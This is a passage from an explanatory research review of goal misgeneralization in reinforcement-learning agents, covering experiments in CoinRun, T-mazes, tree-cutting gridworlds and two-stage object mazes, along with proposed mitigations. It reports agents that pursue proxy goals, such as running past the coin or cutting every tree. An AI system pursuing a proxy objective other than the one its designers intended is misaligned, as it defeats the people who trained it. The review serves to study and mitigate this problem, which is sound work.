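| Chance of choosing the best action | Chance of having the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
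|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

In every row, moving right has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. Training on Q-values therefore fully reinforces moving right with the key but does not discourage moving right without it. Training on advantages strongly discourages moving right without the key, and barely reinforces moving right with it once the agent does so reliably.

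With unlimited data, both scores would give the same average update, but they differ in practice because training uses small batches. In the second row of the table, if a batch has ten visits to that location, there is an 83% chance that the agent has the key in all ten. Updates based on Q-values would then strengthen "move right" with nothing to connect it to the key, while the advantages would be too small to change the network much. A weak training signal may therefore protect a feature the agents have already learned here, although in the yellow-line mazes it may have stopped agents from learning a second one.

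Suau trained agents with PPO and with REINFORCE, using ten random seeds in each of the three mazes. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and test versions of the mazes, but agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the test versions. After 100,000 steps in the Frozen T-Maze, the advantage agent used the signal throughout, while the Q-value agent ignored it everywhere except in the starting cell.

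But PPO normally uses advantages already, and it failed in these mazes in the earlier study. Suau attributes this failure to normalisation, a step in most PPO implementations that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard spread. If every advantage in a batch is tiny, normalisation makes them large and removes the protection. In Key2Door, PPO did poorly in the test version with normalisation and well without it. This is good evidence for the explanation because the comparison changes one step of the algorithm and keeps the maze the same. Larger batches also helped agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

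In the Frozen T-Maze experiment, the Q-value agent settled on one path for each signal, but the advantage agent continued to use several of the equally short paths. The advantage agent may have kept using the signal because its location never fully revealed what the signal had been. If so, the advantage helped by preserving varied behaviour, and the reweighting of rare mistakes may have mattered less. A test could force both agents to follow the same paths during training and compare what they remember.

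The theorem also has a condition that many algorithms do not meet. If a network estimates both Q and V and ignores the key in both, its Q estimates are the same with or without the key. Suau makes no claim about larger environments and says that using advantages does not guarantee a correct representation.

### The brake light

Research on imitation learning, in which a network learns to predict an expert's actions from recordings of the expert, described a similar problem earlier. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can observe the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recordings well, because a driver who is braking usually goes on braking, but the light is an effect of braking. *Causal Imitation Learning under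 Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) explains that the hazard on the road causes both the braking and the light.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in several games and control tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the observations. In Pong, this made the network better at predicting the expert's moves on recordings it had not trained on, but worse at playing. They cite a similar result from a driving simulator. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one that did not, but it had about twice as many collisions and drove an average distance of 144.92, compared with 268.95 for the other network.

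In these cases, the correlation comes from the expert's behaviour and breaks once the learner acts for itself. A car that brakes only when its brake light is already on will never start braking. If its network were learning by reinforcement, it would soon be penalised for this. In the Frozen T-Maze, by contrast, the agent's behaviour maintains the correlation, so relying on it doesn't reduce the agent's reward until the ice pushes the agent off its path.

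De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to train a network that could ignore any chosen set of inputs, try different sets in the environment and favour those that earned the most reward. In two control tasks, this identified the true causes after tens of episodes. It would not work as easily in the Frozen T-Maze, because an agent that follows its usual paths earns the same reward whether or not it ignores the signal.

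### Cutting down the last tree

An agent's success can also change the environment itself. Shah and colleagues put an agent in a 10-by-10 grid with ten trees and rewarded it with 1 point for each tree it cut down. Trees grow back faster when more of them are left. With n trees standing, the probability of a new one is

$$r=\max\left(10^{-6},\;0.3\times\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

The chance that a new tree grows at each step is about 29% with nine trees on the grid, 22% with five and 9% with one. With none, it is one in a million. The agent learns continuously and the grid never resets, so it should cut fewer trees when they are scarce.

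At first the agent moved at random and rarely cut a tree, so the grid usually stayed full and any improvement in its cutting brought more reward. It became good enough to clear every tree from most of the 256 copies of the grid it was training in, and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to cut trees only when there were seven or more. Runs with other random seeds followed the same course. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees never grew back.

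Early in training, the tree-cutting agent was too unskilled to run out of trees, so its experience did not distinguish cutting sustainably from cutting as fast as possible. As in the Frozen T-Maze, the agent's own behaviour determined what it could learn from. But the tree-cutting agent reached an unfamiliar situation just by becoming more skilled, whereas the T-Maze agent's skill kept it in familiar situations until the ice changed its environment.

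Shah and colleagues classify this as goal misgeneralization, with "chop trees as fast as possible" as the wrong goal. Another explanation is that the agent had the right goal but had not yet learned that cutting the last tree would greatly reduce its later reward. An empty grid gave the agent very little to learn from, so its slow recovery does not show that it needed more than the small amount of tuning allowed under their definition. One could test this by putting a few trees back and measuring how quickly the agent learned to spare them.

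### Habits and wrong goals

It is also debatable whether the maze agents have wrong goals. Suau and colleagues describe their results as failures to generalise to other trajectories, and distinguish them from the results of Langosco and colleagues, who deliberately built the proxy into their training levels.

Key2Door comes closest to the familiar examples of goal misgeneralization. An agent that starts near the door without the key and walks to the door appears to have learned to reach the door instead of opening it. In Diversion, the agent behaves in the bottom row as if it were still in the top row, which looks more like a mistake about where it is. The Frozen T-Maze could be either kind of error. After the ice has pushed the agent onto the lower path, it could be aiming for the end of whichever path it is on, or for the goal that matches the signal while wrongly treating the signal as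 purple. Both explanations predict the same route, and both are consistent with the switched-signal experiment, which shows that the network ignores the signal.

The formal definitions do not settle the matter. A fixed rule for each cell would explain the T-Maze agent's route perfectly, so the result of the agents-and-devices test would again depend on which devices the list included. The agent would probably meet Shah and colleagues' capability requirement, since it used the signal earlier in training and could soon relearn to use it, but nobody has tested whether it would.

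Each of the three mazes also has only one layout, so the training is less diverse than Langosco and colleagues consider necessary for goal misgeneralization. An agent that knows one route through one maze has few skills it could use to pursue the wrong goal. A better test would train something like the office robot in thousands of different buildings, each with a short corridor to the coffee machine, and then place it in new buildings where that corridor is blocked. If the robot found its way around an unfamiliar building and still came back with copies, habit alone probably wouldn't explain its behaviour.

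## Different errors in the policy and in the value estimate

PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, alongside a critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Suau's results in Key2Door showed that the way training scores an action can affect what the agent learns. In PPO, that score depends on the critic's predictions. Langosco and colleagues tested the actor and critic separately in CoinRun and concluded that they had learned different wrong goals.

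### How the critic trains the actor

The agent plays for a while, and at every step the critic predicts the discounted reward still to come, V(s). After each action, PPO compares that prediction with the reward r the agent received plus the critic's next prediction:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

If δ is positive, the step went better than the critic predicted. The estimated advantage of an action adds up these differences from that step onwards, giving less weight to later ones:

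$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k\ge t}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k$$

PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable. With the settings Langosco and colleagues used, its objective stops encouraging further change once an action's probability has moved by about 20% since the agent collected the data. PPO also adjusts the critic so that its predictions are closer to the returns that followed.

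The setting λ determines how much the advantage depends on actual rewards. When λ is 0, the advantage uses only the next reward and the next prediction. When λ is 1, the later predictions cancel out, leaving the actual return minus the critic's first prediction. Langosco and colleagues set γ to 0.999 and λ to 0.95, so a reward 20 steps after an action has a weight of 0.35, and a reward 100 steps after the action has a weight of about 0.005. Distant rewards therefore affect an action's advantage mostly through the critic's predictions.

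A wrong prediction can then redirect the actor. Suppose the coin is on a ledge ten steps away and there is nothing at the right-hand end, but the critic values being further right. It predicts a return of 6 from the agent's position and from everywhere on the way to the ledge, and 7 from everywhere to the right. The coin is worth 10. Until training corrects the critic, the advantages of the first step in each direction are:

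| λ | Running right | Climbing to the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 2.45 |
| 1 | −6.00 | 3.91 |

With λ at 0, the critic's error trains the actor to move away from the coin. With λ at 0.95, the actual reward makes climbing the better choice, but only if the agent sometimes climbs. If it always runs right, the correction has to come from the critic, whose prediction for the right-hand end should fall as the agent keeps arriving there and getting no reward. An error in the first prediction, V(s_t), does less harm because PPO subtracts the same amount whichever action the agent takes, so, as Suau notes, the error does not bias the average update.

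In basic CoinRun, neither correction can happen because valuing the wall instead of the coin never makes the critic's predictions wrong. The coin is always at the wall, so a critic that values the wall and a critic that values the coin can make identical predictions and give the actor identical advantages. The value the critic places on the wall therefore can't have trained the actor, through the advantages, to ignore the coin, and a critic that valued the coin would not have trained the actor to pursue it.

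### The coin and the permeable wall

Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by comparing its average value estimate for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin visible. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

They also mapped how strongly each pixel affected the critic's output. In these maps, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They treat this second result cautiously because such maps are hard to interpret. For example, a buzzsaw, which kills the player, sometimes appeared to raise the predicted value. The maps also don't rule out that the coin had some effect on the critic.

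Part of the first result is weaker evidence of an error in the critic than it seems. A critic is meant to predict the reward that the current policy will earn, and this policy usually runs past a coin in the middle of a level. Even a perfect critic would therefore add little value for a coin that the agent is about to miss. The high value at the end of a level with no coin is a clearer error, because the agent will earn nothing there.

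The second test used an end wall that the agent could pass through. If the actor had the goal that the critic's values suggest, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's value peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall.

Langosco and colleagues infer that the actor's goal was to move right and the critic's was to reach the wall. They attribute the difference to the different inductive biases of the actor and critic, and call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They add that such a difference could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function.

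### Different goals or different tasks

The conclusion about a correct critic holds for basic CoinRun even without the permeable wall, because the training levels do not determine the actor's goal, regardless of its critic. The claim about inductive biases needs more support.

The actor and critic had different tasks. Moving right is a good choice almost everywhere in a CoinRun level, so the actor needs little information about how far the agent has come. The critic does need that information, because the expected return changes as the agent gets closer to the coin. With γ at 0.999, a coin 100 steps away has a discounted value of about 9.05 and a coin one step away almost 10, and an agent near the start also has more chances to die. Two identical networks with identical biases could therefore learn to rely on different features simply because one predicts returns and the other chooses actions.

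The permeable wall was also unfamiliar to both the actor and the critic. In training, the episode ended when the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so the actor never learned what to do after arriving. An actor heading for the wall would also press right in the last few steps, which would carry it through a permeable wall. The goals of moving right and reaching the wall would therefore lead to different behaviour only on the far side, where every image is new. The actor's failure to turn back fits the goal of moving right, but it would also fit an actor whose goal was to reach the wall and which had never had to turn back for it.

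A trained PPO agent does not choose actions by maximising its critic's value estimate. The critic affects the actor only during training, so a disagreement between them in a new environment means that two functions that worked together in training have generalized differently.

The 950 images and 114 wall crossings are good evidence about the agent that produced them, but that is only one agent, trained on one game with one algorithm. Repeating the test in Cheese in the Corner would be informative because no single direction is nearly always right in a maze, so the actor would have to use more information about its location.

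### Shared and separate networks

Langosco and colleagues' actor and critic were small networks on top of a shared convolutional network that processed the image. This gives the critic a second way to influence the actor, because errors in the critic's predictions change the shared layers, which also supply the actor's features. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, the shared features may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy if the critic's training signal dominates.

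Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this sharing causes overfitting. In their example from Ninja, another Procgen game, two levels begin with nearly the same scene but different backgrounds. The right first move is the same in both, but a PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. The shorter level therefore has the higher value, and the critic can predict this only by memorising something like the background colour. If the layers are shared, the actor may learn to rely on the background too.

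Raileanu and Fergus say that giving the actor and critic separate networks did not solve the problem. They cite earlier work in which full separation made training much worse, and explain that the actor's own training signal is too sparse and noisy for it to learn good visual features. Their method, DAAC, keeps the critic separate but trains the actor's network to predict advantages as well as to choose actions. Advantages depend less on how much of the level remains than values do.

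With PPO's score across the Procgen games set to 100, DAAC scored 131 on the training levels and 162 on new ones. A rival method that also separates the actor and critic, but still trains the actor's network to predict values, scored higher on the training levels (145) and lower on new ones (152). Raileanu and Fergus also tested two partial versions of DAAC on four games. One used separate networks but trained the actor's network to predict values instead of advantages, and the other predicted advantages but used a single network. Both did worse than the full method, which suggests that the critic's training signal was harming the actor's features.

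Later results on full separation are different. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) found that PPO with fully separate networks did better than PPO with a shared network on both training and new levels of Procgen. It also did better than a shared network with four times as many parameters, so extra capacity does not explain the gain.

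They then measured what information each network extracted from the image. Compared with the shared network, the separate actor held 20% less information about which training level it was in, and the separate critic held 35% more. The actor and critic can have conflicting needs. For example, an agent on an imaginary assembly line accepts or rejects parts, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. The actor needs to know only whether the current part is defective, while the critic needs to know how many parts remain. The critic doesn't need to know whether the current part is defective, because a perfect agent earns the same reward either way. If the shared layers kept only what the critic needed, the actor could do no better than reject every part.

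The critic still influences the actor when the two use separate networks. Garcin and colleagues found that the separate actor held 37% more information about value than the shared network, although it was not trained to predict value. It extracted almost the same proportion of the available information, but its observations contained more of it. The researchers conclude that the critic, through the advantages, steers the actor towards experiences that help the critic predict value. An error in the critic could therefore change which parts of a level the actor visits.

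None of these experiments moved the coin. An agent that runs to the wall gets the maximum score on ordinary new levels, so a better score there may reflect greater skill at pursuing the same wrong goal. Separate networks might not help at all when the coin is moved, because in basic CoinRun the actor can act well without seeing the coin. A network that keeps only the information it needs to choose actions may therefore not represent the coin. To test this, one could train agents with shared and separate networks on CoinRun levels, with the coin moved in 0, 1 or 2% of them, and compare how often each agent misses the coin at test time.

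### Agents without a separate actor

DQN learns a value for every action and chooses the action with the highest value, so it has no separate actor whose errors could differ from those in its value estimate. If the split between actor and critic were necessary for goal misgeneralization, DQN agents would not run past the coin. But the argument from underspecification applies to them too, because "moving right is valuable" and "moving towards the coin is valuable" predict the same rewards in basic CoinRun.

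Testing this in CoinRun is difficult because value-based agents are often poor at the game. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) introduced EDE, a relative of DQN that seeks out situations where several value estimates disagree. EDE did well on some Procgen games, but in CoinRun it scored 6.6 on the training levels and 6.7 on new ones, compared with 9.4 and 8.6 for PPO. The coin is worth 10, so EDE failed to get it about a third of the time even with the coin in its usual place. If EDE missed a coin that had been moved, it would be hard to tell whether it had learned the wrong goal or lacked skill.

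The reason for this weakness is unclear. Jiang and colleagues found that DQN learned single Procgen levels about as efficiently as PPO, so the difficulty seems to come from learning many levels at once. Giving the network the level's identity did not improve training. In a simpler 5-by-5 grid, they kept the same value-learning rule and changed only how the agent explored. An agent that favoured actions it had rarely tried reached the goal from a new starting corner much more reliably than one that explored at random. How an agent explores can therefore affect generalization even when the algorithm has no actor and no neural network, although this experiment showed a difference in skill rather than in goals.

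Comparisons between algorithms usually change several things at once. For instance, DQN's success in Suau and colleagues' mazes depended on having enough varied training experience, so the absence of an actor probably did not protect it. Shah and colleagues' V-MPO agents also ran past the coin, but V-MPO, like PPO, trains an actor with a learned value estimate.

Suau's later comparison of Q-values with advantages comes closest to changing only the algorithm, but its mazes do not clearly distinguish wrong goals from bad habits. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does measure goals, but it varies the choice of training levels and always trains the agent with PPO.

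## Earlier training and the order of tasks

Most of the agents described so far started with random weights and trained on a single task. An agent that has already trained on something else starts a new task with features and preferences from the old one. Two agents with different earlier training could therefore reach the same score on the same training levels but pursue different goals when the levels change.

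Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and training on a second task may erase the goal learned in the first in the same way. Something like this happened in the Frozen T-Maze, where PPO agents stopped using the signal once it no longer affected their reward. But in the 2026 experiments that also compared shape with colour, Brown and Young found that PPO agents kept preferences from an earlier task after those preferences no longer earned reward.

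### Training on one object and then another

Brown and Young's mazes are 8-by-8 grids in which each square has a one-in-five chance of being a wall. In training, the agent has to reach one of the 12 goal objects, such as a blue diamond. In two-stage training, the agent learns to reach one goal and then continues training with the same network in mazes with another goal. The main analysis covers 108 agents. Brown and Young fitted their predictive model to 298, including agents whose training mazes also contained a distractor, an object other than the goal.

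In each of the 276 test pairs, an agent could reach either object or neither. Brown and Young scored the objects with the Elo system, which ranks chess players by their results against each other. If objects A and B have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the agent should choose A over B with probability

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points corresponds to choosing A 76% of the time, and a lead of 400 points to 91%. "Neither" counted as another option, with a score of zero, so a negative score means that the agent fails to reach the object more often than it reaches it. Most objects had negative scores, but agents trained with more colours and shapes pursued more of the objects.

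The scores predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.73% of held-out pairs, excluding pairs where its rates of reaching the two objects differed by less than ten percentage points. A single scale can't represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A), so strong preferences of this kind must have been uncommon.

### What the first task leaves behind

An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds. An agent trained only on the red cross did not have these preferences.

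To check that this was typical, Brown and Young compared two-stage agents that differed in a single feature of the first goal. For blue, they compared agents whose first goal was a blue object with agents whose first goal was a red or black object of the same shape. Both groups had the same second goal. Agents valued a feature much more if it had been part of their first goal, even though it was absent from the second. Since both groups had trained in two stages, the difference must come from what the first stage contained.

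Earlier preferences can also hinder new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than the agent trained only on a red cross, and its preference for red became stronger. On average, the two-stage agents whose goals shared a feature valued that feature more and the new feature of the second goal less.

The training curves suggest why. Reward often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but in some cases it did not drop, because the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued. An agent that goes to anything red will reach the red cross from the start, so it makes few mistakes that would teach it about the shape. This resembles gradient starvation, except that the stronger feature gets its advantage from an earlier task.

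Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, called blocking. A rat that has learned to expect food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the tone already predicts the food. Brown and Young note that their model closely resembles the Rescorla-Wagner model of conditioning, which predicts blocking.

If an old preference hinders a new one, the order of the tasks should matter. Brown and Young found that order did matter when the two goals shared a feature. Agents were often much less likely to value the cross shape if it was the second goal than if it was the first. When the goals had nothing in common, the order had no strong effect.

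These results may seem to conflict with the forgetting in the Frozen T-Maze. Perhaps the T-Maze agents forgot because they kept observing the signal, so every update could change how the network responded to it. After the switch from a blue diamond to a red cross, blue and diamonds no longer appeared in the mazes, so training had less opportunity to change the network's response to them. One could test this explanation by adding small blue marks to the second-stage mazes without changing the reward. If it is right, the preference for blue should fade faster.

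### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young wanted to predict an agent's preferences from its list of training goals alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them.

A vector φ describes each object, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 for everything else. The ten numbers form a second vector, w. A matrix S, the same for all agents, sets how strongly each feature responds to training. The value of an object is

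$$v=\phi\cdot Sw$$

and the probability that the agent goes to it, when the only alternative is to reach nothing, is

$$\Pi=\frac{e^{v}}{1+e^{v}}$$

With two objects in the maze, the probability of choosing the first is $e^{v_1}/(e^{v_1}+e^{v_2}+1)$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the objects' values. Each object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape.

The simulated training increases Π for the current goal, with a bonus for remaining uncertain:

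$$J=\Pi+\tau h(\Pi)$$

Here h is the entropy, which is largest when Π is one half, and τ sets the size of the bonus. Without the bonus, the value would keep rising indefinitely. The gradient of J is

$$\nabla_w J=(1-\tau v)\,\Pi(1-\Pi)\,S^{T}\phi$$

This is zero when v reaches 1/τ, so the goal's value settles there. The gradient always points in the direction $S^T\phi$, which depends only on the goal and the matrix. Starting from weights $w_0$, training therefore moves w along that direction until the goal has its target value:

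$$w=w_0+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^{2}}\,S^{T}\phi$$

Each stage projects the weights onto the set of weights that give the current goal a value of 1/τ. This is the smallest change that achieves that value, so the rest of what the agent has learned stays largely unchanged.

Suppose shape has a salience of 2 and each colour a salience of 1, with no other entries in S. The weights start at zero and the target value is 2. The first goal is a red cross. In the order (cross, red, blue), $S^T\phi$ is (2, 1, 0), and its squared length is 5. The weights become 2/5 of this vector, or (0.8, 0.4, 0). Multiplying these weights by the saliences gives a value of 1.6 for the cross and 0.4 for red. The cross contributes four times as much value as red because salience affects both how fast a weight grows and how much the weight counts.

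The second goal is a blue cross. It already has a value of 1.6 because of its shape, so training adds only 0.4, of which 0.32 goes to the cross shape and 0.08 to blue. The agent now values the cross shape at 1.92, red at 0.4 and blue at 0.08. Training on the blue cross alone would have given blue a value of 0.4.

In this example, the red cross has a value of 2.32 and the blue cross a value of 2. When the agent goes to one of the two, it should choose the red cross 58% of the time, even though its latest training rewarded only the blue one. Someone who knew only the second stage would not expect this, because the mazes in that stage contain no red objects and the agent reliably goes to the blue cross in them.

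Red persists because, under the formula, training on a blue cross never changes the weight for red. If the second stage included the red cross as a distractor, choosing it would reduce reward, and the gradient should gain a term that lowers the distractor's value. Like the other proxies, an old goal is therefore more likely to survive if training seldom penalises it.

The real matrix also has entries that link different features, because training on one feature sometimes changed how much agents valued another. For example, diamonds and circles are similar in the fitted matrix, so an agent trained on diamonds should also value circles, although no agent was trained on a circle. Diamonds and rings are opposed in the matrix.

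Brown and Young fitted 57 parameters to all 298 agents: 55 for the matrix, one for τ and one for the starting weights. With these parameters, the projection formula reproduces the case of the red diamond and red cross. An agent that trains on the red diamond and then the red cross should value the cross shape at about 0.3 and red at about 1.2. An agent that trains only on the red cross should value the shape at about 1.6 and red at slightly below zero.

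### How much the order matters

Brown and Young compared their model with simpler ones by measuring how far each model's predicted choice probabilities were from the observed frequencies. Zero would be a perfect score. The table's second column gives the result for agents left out of the fitting. The third column gives the result when they fitted each model to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict agents with two.

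| Model | Error on held-out agents | Error on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same, but ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Adds interactions between features, drops links between them | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| Drops links between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Same, but ignores every stage except the last | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

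The last stage alone predicts choices much worse than the whole history, so the first stage clearly matters. But ignoring the order barely increases the error on held-out agents, which is awkward for a theory of sequential training. The difference of 0.002 is smaller than the standard error of either figure, about 0.003. The two models also predicted the preferred object about equally often, in 87.71% and 87.10% of cases. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for little of the variation in preferences, and that their model may not yet fully describe them.

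The worked example shows why the two models are hard to tell apart:

| Assumption about training | Cross | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross first, then blue cross | 1.92 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Both goals at the same time | 1.78 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Blue cross only | 1.60 | 0 | 0.40 |

All three versions make the cross by far the most valuable feature. The order mainly determines whether the agent prefers red or blue, and this affects few of the test pairs. Even this difference disappears when the two goals have no feature in common and S has no links between features.

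The last column of the comparison with rival models is a better test of order than Brown and Young's fits to all the agents, in which the model without order could partly compensate by adjusting its saliences. When fitted to agents with one stage of training, the full model, the model without order and the model with only the last stage should all arrive at the same values, because these agents have no order to ignore and no earlier stage to forget. The models should then differ only in how they apply those values to a second stage. In this column, taking account of the order reduced the error from 0.202 to 0.185.

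Assuming that the values of features add up also increases the error. Brown and Young fitted a separate value to every feature for every agent, which gives the lowest error any additive model could achieve on the full data. This error was 0.125, compared with 0.092 when they fitted a separate value to every object. Their own model had an error of 0.151 on the same data. So more than half of the gap between 0.151 and 0.092 comes from assuming additivity, and the rest from predicting the values from the training history.

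Some preferences are also harder to predict than 87.71% suggests. When Brown and Young counted only the episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects, the model picked the right object in 79.03% of pairs. This count probably includes more pairs of objects that the agent seldom pursued.

All 298 agents used the same convolutional network and PPO, and trained in the same kind of maze for one or two stages. Each sequence of goals had only one seed, so individual cases like the red diamond and red cross are weaker evidence than the averages. A method such as DQN might behave differently, because its replay buffer can still contain experience from the first task during the second. No independent tests of latent policy gradients seem to exist yet.

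Brown and Young also suggest that old values and salience might matter less after much longer training, since research on supervised learning has found that networks trained this way generalized better. Their own model predicts otherwise, because its weights stop changing once the current goal reaches its target value. Extending the second stage to ten times its length and testing the agents along the way would show whether the effect weakens.

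### Primacy bias

Earlier research had found that a network's first experiences can do lasting damage to its skill, but that research did not measure goals. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) uses "primacy bias" to mean a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) extends the term to language models that carry over poor features from pre-training.

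In their most extreme experiment, Nikishin and colleagues used SAC, an off-policy algorithm, to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. They collected only 100 data points, updated the network on them 100,000 times, and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new steps.

A second experiment makes it unlikely that poor data caused this, even though an agent that performs badly also collects bad examples. The researchers trained an agent with nine updates per step, which was enough to make it fail, and gave its stored experience to a new network. The new network learned quickly from the same data, so the failing agent had collected what it needed but could not learn from it.

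Their remedy is to periodically reset some or all of the network's layers to random values while keeping the stored experience. Resets raised SAC's score across a set of control tasks from 501 to 656, and more than doubled its score with 32 updates per step. Two standard ways of preventing overfitting, penalising large weights and randomly switching off units, did not remove the problem.

Brown and Young say their results are consistent with this research. But their two-stage agents usually recovered quickly after the goal changed, whereas the overtrained robot never learned its task. Their agents' networks could still learn, but the agents kept the old preferences.

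Agents valued the new feature less when their two goals shared a feature than when the goals had nothing in common. A general loss of learning ability also does not explain this difference, because both groups had been through a first stage and both groups' networks should have become less adaptable. The lack of errors to learn from explains it more directly.

An experiment by Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is closer to goal misgeneralization, because early training changed what a network did on new data while barely affecting its training performance. They trained image classifiers for 2,500 rounds. During the first 1,000, they either started with a fraction of the images and gradually added the rest, or gave every image a wrong label and gradually corrected the labels. They also tried wrong labels that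 changed from round to round. For the remaining 1,500 rounds, all the networks trained on the full set with correct labels. They ended up almost as accurate on the training images as a network given normal data throughout, but considerably less accurate on new images.

Igl and colleagues suggest that a network keeps reusing features from its early training, even when these generalize poorly. In reinforcement learning, early training differs from later training because the agent at first sees only what is near its starting point, and the errors in its critic's predictions change as training continues.

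The ITER method periodically trains a new network to imitate the current agent and then replaces the agent with it. The new network learns from an agent that already behaves well, so it avoids most of the early changes. Adding ITER to PPO improved average performance on new levels in six Procgen games. In one of these games, Climber, performance improved on new levels but not on the training levels.

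Training a new network to imitate an agent should work well for removing a leftover goal, though nobody seems to have tried it. Suppose an agent has trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. If a new network learns to imitate the agent only in mazes with red crosses, it has little chance to learn a preference for blue diamonds. The new network might also value the cross shape more than the original agent did, or it might copy the agent by relying on red alone.

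### Loss of plasticity

Researchers now usually discuss these effects as part of a broader problem called loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn from new data as training continues. It affects PPO as well as off-policy algorithms. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO agents for ten rounds on a simple grid game and on CoinRun, with 100 new levels in each round. Agents that kept their network did worse than agents that started each round with a new one, even though the new levels came from the same distribution as the old ones.

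In another condition, the researchers added the new levels to the old ones instead of replacing them. In the grid game, agents with earlier training then did somewhat better on their training levels than agents that had restarted from scratch, but worse on unfamiliar levels.

Resetting only the last layer had helped some of Nikishin and colleagues' agents, but it did not solve the problem here, possibly because PPO keeps no store of past experience from which a reset layer could relearn. Methods that continually pull the weights back towards their initial values, or towards new random ones, worked better. Juliani and Ash also found that agents with larger weights and more inactive units tended to lose more performance, but they note that these correlations do not establish a cause.

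Explanations for the primacy bias have changed since 2022. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), recent research focuses less on early overfitting and more on measurable changes in the network, such as inactive units, growing weights and less varied features. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) cite work by Hussing and colleagues that attributes the bias to value estimates that grow out of control early in training, when the agent has tried too few actions. In Bordne and Biedenkapp's own experiments with SAC on noisy control tasks, plasticity fell most early in training, but the main cause of failure on the hardest tasks was unstable value estimates rather than a gradual loss of plasticity. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*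 (2026) links plasticity loss in PPO to how much the agent varies its actions.

These explanations concern whether an agent can still learn. An agent with low plasticity might keep an old goal because it cannot learn a better one, but low reward during training would usually reveal the problem. A leftover preference that does not lower reward in training is harder to notice, and none of these plasticity studies tested for one.

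### Moving the coin early or late

Order could matter within a single task too. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents mostly learned to go for the coin when 2% of their training levels had it in an unusual place, but those levels were mixed in with the rest. To test this, researchers could train one group of agents on the moved-coin levels first and another group on them last, keeping the levels and the amount of training the same.

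Latent policy gradients predict that the order of tasks affects how much the agent values each feature. Suppose the coin and the wall are equally salient features and the target value is again 2. If the agent first trains on ordinary levels, where it finds the two together, each acquires a value of 1. Training on levels with the coin elsewhere then raises the coin's value to 2 and leaves the wall's at 1. If the agent instead trains on those levels first, the coin's value reaches 2 before the agent ever finds it beside the wall. The total is then already 2 when ordinary levels begin, so the wall acquires no value.

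This calculation ignores the wall, which is still there in the moved-coin levels. An agent that runs past the coin to the wall loses reward, which should reduce the wall's value and narrow the gap between the two groups. Even so, moving the coin early should still work better. But if forgetting during a long run of ordinary levels makes the agent stop attending to the coin, as the T-Maze agents stopped using their signal, then moving the coin late would work better.

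## Whether the agent has one wrong goal or several

In the latent policy gradient model, an agent can value the coin and the wall at the same time. An agent might learn both tendencies, with the situation determining which one controls its behaviour. Most other explanations treat training as a choice between the intended goal and a single proxy, and focus on what favours the proxy.

### Cheese or corner

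The most detailed evidence comes from one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. In training, the cheese was at a random spot in the top-right five-by-five region, and the agent learned to reach it in nearly every maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied what the agent did when the cheese was elsewhere in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). In some mazes it went to the cheese, in others it headed for the top-right corner, and occasionally it reached neither.

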